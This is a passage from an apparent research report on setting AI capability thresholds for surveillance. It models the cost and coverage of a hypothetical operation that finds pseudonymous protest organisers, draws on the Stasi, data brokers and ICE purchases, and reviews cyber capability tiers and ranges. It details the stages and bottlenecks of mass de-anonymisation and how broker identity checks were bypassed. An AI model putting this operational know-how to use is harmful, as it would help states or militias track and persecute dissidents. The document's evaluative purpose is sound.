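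The proposed threshold was 25,000 tracked people at no more than $500 each. At $325 per person, the service meets the cost condition but not the coverage condition. It would have about $8 million left from the $12.5 million budget, but spending more wouldn't produce text from people who never post. A developer should therefore report cost together with coverage, because an operation can look cheap if it tracks only people who are easy to find.

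Identification accounts for less than 3% of the total, although it is the stage that Lermen and colleagues priced. Continued watching accounts for 39%, and its price is a guess. If that price were $200 a person instead of $100, the result would be $452. An experiment that kept records current for a few months would improve the estimate more than measuring the cost of identification again.

The second look saves far more than it costs. Without it, the service would try to identify all 427,600 flagged accounts and then watch about 235,000 people, which would raise the total cost to $27.6 million, or $1,993 per tracked person. But the table assumes the best case, in which the second look removes 99% of the false flags. If one in ten false flags belonged to a lookalike and the second look caught only half of these, the cost would be $408 per tracked person.

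The size of the target group matters even more. If only 500 people had organised protests instead of 50,000, the service would still have to screen 40 million accounts and check about 400,000 false flags. Its total cost would fall by only 37%, and it would track about 139 people at roughly $20,600 each. Cost per person is therefore a poor measure of the danger to a small movement, since a government may gladly pay $20,600 to find an important organiser.

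The screening price is the least certain of the assumptions based on model prices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which cites Stanford's AI Index, a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $0.07 per million tokens by October 2024. At that price, processing the roughly 100,000 tokens that Du and colleagues' AutoProfiler used per Twitter profile would cost 0.7 cents. Screening a profile for one cent is therefore possible, but a model that weak might not achieve the assumed recall and false positive rate. If the service instead paid $0.59 per profile, the cost of a full AutoProfiler profile, screening would cost $23.6 million in total and the cost per tracked person would be about $2,000.

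### When the model gets ten times cheaper

Suppose the price of the model's work falls tenfold and nothing else changes. The first four items in the table fall from $2.5 million to $250,000, but fixed costs and staff stay at $2 million, so the cost per tracked person only halves, from $325 to about $162. Another tenfold fall would reduce it to $146, and even a free model would leave it at $144.

This makes the tenfold rule hard to apply to one component. Staab and colleagues estimated a hundredfold saving for profiling Reddit users, which would easily satisfy the rule for that task, but the saving for a whole operation could be much smaller.

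The calculation also assumes that the service does the same work as before and keeps the savings. It might instead spend them on having the model read more of each person's posts or try each identification several times, which could raise coverage. It could also use the same system against other groups. If the $2 million were spread over ten operations of this size, the fixed cost would be about $14 per tracked person instead of $144. The cost per person would then fall most for a government that tracks the most people.

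### How fast model prices are falling

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance falls. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. For the models with the best performance for their price, they found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year.

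The rate varied widely. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year at the highest range of scores and only 1.7 a year at the lowest. For software tasks, the central estimate was a factor of 4.7 a year, but the data were consistent with no fall.

Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model scored highest rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because better results required larger models and more reasoning. A service that always bought the best model could face rising costs, and a more dangerous model can come with a higher cost per tracked person. Suppose a new model tripled the invented service's model costs to $7.5 million but let it track 25,000 people. The cost per tracked person would rise from $325 to $380, and the service would now meet both conditions of the threshold.

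*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates a still faster decline. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives the example of an OpenAI model from early 2025 that cost $0.30 per GPQA question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for $0.0004 per question. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the decline slows from about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given level of performance to 32% two years later.

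*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared list prices across models of equal estimated capability and found a much slower decline. The price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), but it did not fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu's data can't show whether the cost of a completed task rose or fell. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, taken in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. He has withdrawn the per-task cost result he reported in the first version of the paper. His findings therefore neither contradict nor confirm the per-task declines that Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI report. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest ways to reach each level.

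Some of the remaining difference arises because the studies track different things. Zhu's index covers all the benchmarked models on sale, while the other two follow the cheapest way to reach a given score. However, when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, the price per token still fell by just 37% a year for one level and 57% for a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues also found a faster fall at the higher level, so the choice of level probably explains part of the gap too.

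A security service that wants a fixed level of accuracy at the lowest price is closer to the buyer that Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI have in mind. But their rates may be too high for surveillance. They assume that the buyer keeps switching to the cheapest model, while a real service would have to test each new model and adapt its system. Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which could make those scores cheaper to reach without making it cheaper to find a protest organiser. It would be safest to calculate a range:

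| Estimate | Annual fall in model prices | Cost per tracked person after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, price per token | 40% | $253 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of a benchmark score | 5 to 10 times | $162 to $180 |
| Epoch AI, price of a benchmark score | 13 times | $158 |

Estimates of model prices differ greatly, but estimates of the operation's total cost differ much less because fixed costs and staff make up so much of it.

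### Crossing the threshold without a new capability

The disagreement about how fast prices fall matters more when the model's work makes up most of the cost. If screening costs $0.59 per account, the invented service pays about $2,000 per tracked person, four times the $500 limit. Model prices would have to fall by 81% to meet that limit. This would take about eight months at Epoch AI's rate, roughly nine to twelve months at the rates of Gundlach and colleagues, and more than three years at Zhu's rate. These are extrapolations from short periods, but they show that an operation could become affordable between two evaluations without any model becoming more capable.

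A developer could cause this directly by cutting the price of a model it has already released. PYMNTS reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. But Zhu found that the list prices of existing models barely moved during his study, and that the fall in quality-adjusted prices came from new models. Half of that fall occurred in February and September 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data.

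Many of the new models that lower costs are small, and a developer may not test them thoroughly because a larger model has already passed. If a threshold includes cost, a small model with the same accuracy at a tenth of the price needs its own evaluation. The developer should also record the date of the prices it used and recalculate the cost when they change. If it records the number of tokens, anyone can update the cost by multiplying that number by the new price.

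Bankston and Soltani proposed that as surveillance gets cheaper, the law should make it harder, for example by requiring a warrant. A developer could also make it harder by limiting how many accounts a customer can process, since the invented operation depends on screening 40 million of them. This wouldn't stop an operator that split the work among many customer accounts carefully enough to avoid detection, or one that downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers. With a downloaded model, the operator's costs would depend less on the developer's prices than on the price of hardware and electricity, and most of that cost would be fixed.

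### Where money is a poor limit

A national security service could probably find $4.5 million for an operation it considered important. East Germany's government clearly accepted a high cost to run the Stasi. For such a state, the limit might be trained staff, secrecy or the number of officers who can act on the results. A cost limit is more informative about a provincial police force or a militia, which might want the same operation but be unable to afford it.

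The cost of tracking also matters less if the government intends to imprison everyone it finds. Tracking someone for $325 a year works out to less than a dollar a day, which is almost certainly less than the cost of keeping them in prison. Cheap tracking matters most to a government that wants to watch many people and arrest only a few.

If money does not restrain a state, the number of people tracked can serve as a second limit. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. A secret police force is unlikely to respect such a cap, but the idea supports including a number of tracked people in a capability threshold, such as the proposed 25,000, which applies however rich the actor is.

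Data may also be free to a state but expensive for anyone else. The invented service pays nothing for the population register. If a private group had to pay 10 cents for each of the 50 million adults, the data would add $5 million and raise the cost per tracked person to $686. Data prices can also depend more on policy than on technology. In Bankston and Soltani's figures, T-Mobile charged police $2,800 for 28 days of phone locations, while Sprint charged $30.

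How much a model saves depends on local wages. If employees did the 427,600 second looks at 15 minutes each, the work would take 106,900 hours. At the FBI's $50 an hour, that would cost $5.3 million and raise the cost per tracked person from $325 to $695. At $5 an hour, the work would cost $534,500 and the cost per tracked person would be $348. At $2 an hour, employees and the model would cost the same. An evaluator who used American wages for a poorer country could greatly overestimate how much the model saves. It is better to report the hours of human work separately and then apply the wages the actor pays.

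## Comparing with existing state tools and data brokers

The invented service's seemingly low cost of $325 per tracked person matters for a threshold only if the service would have paid more, or found fewer people, without the model. That difference is the model's uplift, which can be measured in two ways. Coverage uplift is the extra share of the target group that the same actor can track at the same cost. Cost uplift is the amount the actor saves when tracking the same share.

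These two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose the service can use older tools to track 10,000 of the 50,000 protest organisers for $12.5 million, and is choosing between two models. All figures are assumed.

| Tools | Cost of tracking 10,000 people | People tracked for $12.5 million | Cost uplift | Coverage uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools only | $12.5 million | 10,000 | | |
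| With model A | $2.5 million | 11,000 | 80% | 2 percentage points |
| With model B | $10 million | 25,000 | 20% | 30 percentage points |

Model A does the analysts' existing work much faster, so it has the greater cost uplift, but it misses nearly everyone they missed. Model B costs $8 million to set up, but it can identify people from subtler clues, which gives it by far the greater coverage uplift. Only B reaches the proposed threshold of identifying 25,000 people at $500 each.

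The ranking also depends on the budget. A provincial force with $2.5 million could track 10,000 people with A but couldn't afford to set up B. If older tools couldn't track 25,000 people at any price, an evaluator couldn't calculate a cost uplift at that level. An evaluator should report both measures, using the budget of the actor in the scenario.

### Human informers

The oldest baseline is human labour. In *The Lives of Others*, Jedlitschka (2012) reports that the Stasi had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers in a country of 16.4 million people. That is one employee for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one KGB employee for every 595 inhabitants of the Soviet Union. The Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* gives a ratio of about one informer for every 90 citizens.

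The number of informers is uncertain. Lichter and colleagues used 142,000 for the 1980s, and DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that historians raised the usual estimate from 174,000 to 189,000. The highest figure may include some people twice.

At the Stasi's ratios, a country with 50 million adults would have about 277,000 secret police employees and 576,000 informers. If the employees earned $5 an hour and worked 2,000 hours a year, their wages alone would come to $2.8 billion, about 600 times the cost of the invented operation. This comparison greatly exaggerates the model's uplift, because the Stasi did much more than find protest organisers. Its staff also guarded politicians and checked passports, and its informers infiltrated opposition groups. An informer might also know some of the 10,000 targets whom the model can't find because they have no usable text.

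We can't work out the Stasi's coverage from its files either. Its central card index held information on six million people, about a million of them West Germans. Their files ranged from a few pages from a routine check to more than a hundred volumes, so many of the six million would not count as tracked.

### Data for sale

Data brokers, companies that collect or infer information about people and sell it, provide another baseline. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton and colleagues at Duke University tested how easily a stranger could buy such data. They contacted 12 US brokers and bought from three, paying $0.12 to $0.32 per person for batches of roughly 5,000 to 15,000 people. Every data set identified people individually. One covered 4,951 service members in and around Washington and included their home address, political affiliation,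 religion, net worth and credit rating.

Checks on buyers were inconsistent. One broker said it would have to verify the team's identity unless they paid by wire transfer, so the team paid by wire. All three brokers also sold to the team when it used a .asia web domain and a Singaporean internet address. Two others refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a verified company. Brokers also offered phone location data, but the team didn't buy any, so the study is weaker evidence about location than about addresses.

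Some brokers advertised large orders for as little as $0.01 per person. If a private group could buy data on all 50 million adults in the invented country at that price, it would pay $500,000. This would raise the cost per tracked person from $325 to $361, compared with $686 at $0.10 per person. But the price per record doesn't account for wrong or outdated entries.

Uplift depends on whether a list of the target group already exists. A regime that wants to persecute followers of a religion may be able to buy their names and addresses from a data broker, in which case a language model adds little. Some of the entries will be guesses, since brokers infer part of what they sell. A regime looking for people who organised a protest under pseudonyms is unlikely to find a broker with that list.

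The ODNI Senior Advisory Group (2022), a panel that advised the US Director of National Intelligence, found that commercial data includes sensitive information on "nearly everyone". Governments could once get such information only by targeting someone, if at all. The panel cites a 2019 New York Times investigation that used more than 50 billion locations from over 12 million phones. Well before current language models existed, the reporters identified people in the data within minutes and tracked President Trump through the phone of someone in his Secret Service detail.

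The panel also found that US intelligence agencies did not fully know what they had bought. It recommended that they catalogue their purchases, and noted that earlier attempts to reconstruct them from procurement records had failed. If the agencies can't fully account for their own purchases, an AI developer will struggle to establish what a foreign security service already has.

### What one agency bought in 2025 and 2026

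Federal contract records make it easier to see what US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) buys. Its task differs from tracking dissidents, but many of the tools would be the same.

In September 2025, ICE bought licences for Cobweb and Tangles for about $2.3 million, according to *ICE's Cobweb and Tangles license award* (2026). Tangles monitors social media and can try to identify faces in images. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026) cites reporting that the purchase also included Webloc, which can show which phones were in a place at a given time and where else they went. The award record doesn't name Webloc. *DHS is buying access to real-time location data* (Guerrero, 2026) reports a further $2.9 million contract with the same supplier from April 2026, which could grow to $8.3 million.

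The larger sums go to software that combines data. Palantir, whose platforms track migrants and map potential deportation targets, received $81 million from ICE in 2025 and $97 million in 2026, according to ScheerPost (2026). FedScoop (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, also has a purchase agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion. ICE can use some tools without buying them. *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026), from the campaign No Tech for ICE, says that local police have run thousands of searches for the agency in a network of number-plate cameras covering more than 5,000 communities.

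ICE has these tools but still pays people to locate others. Scripps News reports that in December 2025 ICE awarded contracts worth up to $1.2 billion over two years for "skip tracing", which means confirming where someone lives or works. Most of the companies had not yet received any money at the time of the report. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE plans cash rewards for private bounty hunters* describes monthly batches of 50,000 cases, with a fixed price per case and bonuses for speed and accuracy. It also cites a report of $57.1 million in new orders in August 2026. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that an analysis of an ICE ledger found more than $170 million paid to local police, or set aside to pay them, for locating people.

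Skip tracers start with a name, so their work is more like keeping records current than screening or identifying people. The price per correct address would be a useful check on the assumption that the invented service pays $100 a year to watch each person. Calculating that price requires both the value of the contracts and the number of people the contractors correctly located.

Some of this work already uses AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ICE's contractors use it to help locate people, and 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* reports that ICE has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to a company that sells AI agents for skip tracing. A baseline that included everything ICE uses in 2026 would therefore include some of the AI assistance that the comparison is meant to measure.

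### Choosing the baseline year

A fixed baseline compares every new model with the tools of one past year, while a moving baseline uses whatever is available when each model comes out, including earlier models. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a baseline year for its "net new" criterion, but its baseline for AI self-improvement is its own researchers in 2024. A fixed baseline can therefore use different years for different risks, as long as the developer doesn't move them forward with each release.

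A moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose the invented service could track 10,000 people with the tools of 2021, and each new model lets it track 10% more than the last. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one, and ignored any uplift below 20%, would never add a safeguard, even though the tenth model would let the service track more than 25,000 people. If the developer used the 2021 tools as a fixed baseline, the second model would exceed the 20% cutoff, with an uplift of 21%.

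A moving baseline is still useful for deciding whether to withhold a model. If a security service can download an equally good model for free, withholding the new one may prevent little harm. The developer should therefore report comparisons with both baselines. The fixed baseline shows how much AI has increased surveillance capability since the chosen year, and the moving baseline shows how much the new model adds.

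For surveillance, 2021 is a sensible baseline year because it predates language models that can profile people well from raw text. The evaluator should run the 2021 tools on current data. People have posted more since 2021 and governments have installed more cameras, so giving the older tools older data would credit the model with changes it didn't cause. Suppliers update and withdraw products, so evaluators would need to find or rebuild some of the 2021 tools.

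### A rich state, a poor state and a private group

Suppose three actors each want to find a group of 50,000 people, and each spends its own usual budget. The numbers are invented.

| Actor | Tracked with older tools | Tracked with the model | Extra people | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich surveillance state | 40,000 | 42,500 | 2,500 | 1.06 times |
| Poor state | 2,500 | 12,500 | 10,000 | 5 times |
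| Private group | 50 | 1,000 | 950 | 20 times |

The rich state gains the least in relative terms because it already has phone records, real-name registration of online accounts and a large staff. Most of the people it still misses leave little for a model to read. The state's staff can also do much of the model's work by hand. At roughly an hour per account, reading all 40 million accounts in the invented country would take about 20,000 people one year. An ordinary police force couldn't spare that many, but a service staffed at the Stasi's ratio would need 7% of its employees.

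The poor state has legal powers but few analysts, so AI gives it the largest uplift. That uplift could be smaller in practice if much of the population is offline or writes in a language the model handles badly. The state's baseline should also include anything a foreign supplier would sell it, even if the state hasn't bought it yet.

The private group has the greatest relative gain but still tracks only 2% of the targets. It can't force a platform to reveal a user's name, and it has to pay for data that a state gets free. But a militia that wants to intimidate journalists may need only a few dozen addresses, so its gain of 950 people could matter more than the rich state's gain of 2,500.

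Uplift may therefore be smallest for the actor able to do the most harm. Suppose the rich state imprisons half the people it tracks, while the poor state has room for only one in ten. The rich state would imprison 21,250 people with the model and 20,000 without it, an increase of 1,250. The increase in the poor state would be 1,000. Restricting the model would prevent only a small part of the rich state's repression, but it would still spare 250 more people there than in the poor state.

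Cost uplift could also be large for the rich state even if coverage uplift is small. If a model did the work of 20,000 readers, the state could assign those readers to watch another group, or dismiss them and have fewer employees who might leak information or refuse orders.

### A comparison study

Invented numbers can illustrate uplift, but measuring it requires an experiment. That experiment could follow the same basic design as AI developers' biology trials with novices.

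The evaluators would create 100,000 fictional adults with posts, register entries and commercial records. To keep the base rate at 0.1%, 100 of them would have organised a protest. Because the people are fictional, the evaluators know every right answer, the study exposes no real person, and the model can't have learned about anyone from its training data. The population should also include lookalikes.

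The evaluators would then randomly assign teams of analysts to three groups:

- Older tools only: software and search methods from 2021.
- New model: the same tools plus the model under evaluation.
- Earlier model: the same tools plus the best model already available to the actor.

Every team would get the same data, instructions and number of hours. Comparing the new model with older tools measures uplift over a fixed baseline, and comparing it with the earlier model measures uplift over a moving baseline. The evaluators could release new posts and address changes over a series of simulated months, so that teams also have to keep their records current.

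The main outcomes are coverage, precision and hours worked. If the evaluators record each team's progress throughout the exercise, they can use the same data to calculate both the added coverage for equal hours and the hours saved for equal coverage. Suppose teams with older tools track 20 of the 100 targets in 200 hours on average, while teams with the new model track 20 in 40 hours and 45 in 200. The model then raises coverage by 25 percentage points for equal hours and saves 80% of the hours needed to track 20 people. To compare the teams at equal cost, the evaluators would add up wages, software and the price of running the model.

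The sample size is the number of teams rather than the number of targets. A team that overlooks a useful search may miss many targets at once, so its 100 results are not independent. Suppose coverage varies between teams with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The study would then need about 17 teams per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point uplift at the 5% significance level. With three analysts per team and three groups, that makes 153 people. Detecting a 5-point uplift would take about 64 teams per group, or 576 people, which is probably impractical.

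A smaller trial could easily miss a serious effect. With five teams per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 15 points on either side of the estimate. If such a trial found no difference, the true uplift could still be 10 points.

Several controls are necessary:

- The analysts need proper training in the older tools. If they are novices with unfamiliar software, the baseline will be too weak and the uplift too large.
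- Teams without a model must not use AI elsewhere, including summaries in search engines.
- Teams with a model should get a version that doesn't refuse.
- The people who score the answers should not know which tools a team used, and the evaluators should fix the scoring rules beforehand.

The fictional population is the main weakness. If a language model writes the posts, another model may spot the clues more easily than it would in real writing, which would inflate the measured uplift. The evaluators could check this by repeating part of the study with posts from consenting volunteers. They would also have to correct the results for a population 500 times larger. The study would still leave out anything an informer might contribute.

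### Whether existing tools already suffice

The main objection to a surveillance threshold based on uplift is that repressive governments don't need better models, as the simple rules used in Xinjiang suggest. Sania and colleagues therefore want policymakers to treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as a present risk rather than wait for frontier models to improve. The location data market also supports the objection, since a buyer can often track a phone without analyzing any text.

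Data was plentiful, but there were too few people to make sense of it. Camera and phone records consist of times, places and identifiers that older software can search. Posts and messages are unstructured text, so someone has to work out what they mean. Experts cited by The Record say the nearly infinite volume of open-source information has overwhelmed the US government. Biometric Update's *ICE's contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* reports that tracing people has traditionally taken investigators and contractors substantial manual effort.

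ICE's purchases are some evidence for this reply. ICE had data brokers, face recognition and Palantir's software, but still offered contractors up to $1.2 billion to find people, so its tools evidently hadn't removed the need for labour. However, part of that labour is visiting homes and taking photographs, which a language model can't do. The company selling AI agents to ICE claims that they greatly speed up the search, but a seller's claim is weak evidence of uplift.

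Existing tools are probably enough for a government that wants to detain people by religion or ethnicity, or that already has a list of names. They are much less likely to be enough for finding people by what they wrote under a pseudonym, especially if the government has few analysts. Evaluators could test this by running the comparison study with two target groups, one that appears as a category in commercial data and one defined by pseudonymous posts. If existing tools are enough for both, teams without a model should do about as well as teams with one on each group.

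## What cyber capability tiers show about using benchmarks

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for turning attack results into a threshold. Early evidence about AI hacking was mostly success rates on separate tasks, and much of the privacy evidence still is. Developers now use cyber tests to help decide whether to delay a model's release and who may use it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

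OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. In its definitions of these thresholds, a vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a way to take advantage of such a flaw, and a hardened target is one that is well defended.

| Tier | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation | Tighten security and put safeguards against misuse in place before release |
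| Critical | Find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Have safeguards in place during development too, and halt development until it has specified adequate ones |

The tier definitions describe operations and contain no scores. OpenAI uses scores only as evidence that a model may have reached a tier. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated test scores in advance. A group of company leaders then weighs all the evidence and can ask for further work, such as expert testing, before making a recommendation.

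This lets OpenAI change its tests without changing its thresholds. But words such as "many" and "reasonably hardened" leave a lot to judgement, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about the tier.

Other developers define the danger differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' policies. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High tier without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic once listed cyber operations as a possible threshold but dropped the category in February 2026.

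Surveillance thresholds can likewise be based on an ability, such as tracking 25,000 people, or on a harm, such as the person-years those people spend in prison. An ability is easier to test but is a weaker guide to how bad the result would be.

### From separate challenges to simulated networks

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small test system and retrieve hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one set in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

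The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also has expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved 73%. AISI notes that even these challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines.

AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Anterola and colleagues collected results from several sources:

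| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Range results are closer to a real operation than challenge scores, and they can give a very different impression. Mythos Preview solved most of the expert challenges, but the version AISI first tested completed the range in only 3 of 10 attempts. The 6 of 10 in the table comes from a later version. AISI warns that such updates can change its estimate of a model's abilities without any new release, so a developer may need to repeat its tests after an update.

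Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gives two successes and AISI gives three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Scores also depend on the computing budget. According to Anterola and colleagues, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on the cyber range by up to 59%, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the budget is reported with it. The same probably applies to an agent that searches the web for someone's name, since it can keep searching for as long as its operator pays.

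### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning. The company studied past incidents that had caused severe harm, found that each had required three skills, and chose a test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
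| Finding advanced exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor | Tests isolated skills |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% | Covers only web applications |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | OpenAI's own cyber range | 53% | 80% | Has no active defenders |

OpenAI describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High tier, so a model that falls short on one is probably below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it was High but could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards for that tier.

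Other evidence suggested that the model was less capable. The security company Irregular found that the model succeeded in 86% of attacks on simulated networks, but in none of the scenarios in a harder test of multi-stage operations. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High designation "a conservative deployment posture". The model also never completed AISI's range.

Scoring may explain part of the difference between the two ranges. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. Under this rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81% of scenarios. A model can therefore reach a pass rate of 80% without being able to do the tasks reliably.

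The precaution imposed a fairly small burden. Logged-in users kept access to the model's cyber capabilities by default, subject to monitoring, and only those who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to look for definitive evidence if the High tier had required it to cancel the release.

Precaution can also make a tier less informative. Axios reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was already planning as though every new model could reach High. If a developer treats every model as High, the label still indicates that they all need safeguards but no longer distinguishes the more dangerous ones.

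### Finding that GPT-6 Astra is Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. This conclusion was a stronger claim than OpenAI had made about GPT-5.3-Codex, and it rested on different evidence.

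Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the test material during training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. On the new test, Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. This result is much closer to the definition of Critical than a benchmark score is, because the systems were real and nobody had prepared the answers. But the definition requires a model to do this in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's public account gives details of only two. The findings are also the company's own claims about its model.

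OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The 2025 framework had called for a halt to development until the company specified adequate safeguards for the Critical tier. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that tier, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A developer that adopts a surveillance threshold should therefore specify the safeguards at the same time, because a model may reach the top tier sooner than the developer expects.

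### Finding where AI lowers an attacker's costs

A tier describes what a model must be able to do, but the developer still has to choose which tests to run. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose looking for the stages of an attack where AI would save the attacker most. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, has four steps:

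1. Collect typical attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types.
2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the stages that normally take the most time, money or skill. They used records of past attacks and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage.
3. Test how much a model helps at those stages, for instance by comparing how long the work takes with and without it.
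4. Combine the results into an estimate of how much cheaper the whole attack becomes.

The researchers compare this to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains attacks, and they ask how much a new model lowers the price of carrying them out.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well out of date. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40% on tasks that involved avoiding detection, but only 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They note that existing tests had concentrated on exploitation and often overlooked stages such as evading detection. A developer that ran only those tests would have missed the stage where this model was most useful.

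The method is more convincing for choosing tests than for measuring costs. The published results are mostly success rates, and converting a success rate into a cost saving still takes a lot of judgement.

To see how the method could apply to surveillance, suppose employees in the invented country earn $5 an hour. Screening an account takes them one hour, and identifying its owner takes five.

| Stage | Accounts | Cost by hand | Cost with the model | Saving |
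|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 40 million | $200 million | $400,000 | $199.6 million |
| Identification | 31,996 | About $800,000 | About $128,000 | About $672,000 |

Almost all of the saving comes from screening, but the end-to-end estimate showed that identification limits coverage most. Because cost and coverage can depend most on different stages, an evaluator who tested only one stage could miss a large part of what the model adds. An evaluator should test both and recalculate for each actor, since a small militia with a list of 200 accounts has no screening problem.

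### Turning benchmark scores into expected harm

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate the harm itself. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts used results from a benchmark called Cybench to estimate probabilities for a risk model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each uses the same basic calculation:

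Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI use. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score. Nine human experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts produced estimates on a larger scale. A simulation combined the estimates, including the experts' uncertainty, into a range of possible damage.

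In seven of the nine cases, AI available during the study increased the expected damage. No single factor explained the increase across all attacks. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and regard the estimates as a way for experts to find out where they disagree.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. This is a serious problem for surveillance thresholds, because a benchmark can provide some evidence about whether an operation would succeed but very little about how many governments would try it.

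Suppose ten governments might want to run an operation like the one in the invented country, and each successful operation causes 25,000 person-years of imprisonment. Both numbers are invented.

| Situation | Chance that each government tries in a year | Chance of success | Expected person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10% | 30% | 7,500 |
| Only the chance of success rises | 10% | 50% | 12,500 |
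| Both chances rise | 20% | 50% | 25,000 |

An evaluator who measured only success would find an increase of 5,000 person-years and miss another 12,500. Surveillance may also depend on a few large actors, which the average hides. If only two governments were seriously considering the operation, knowing their plans would matter more than any average over ten governments.

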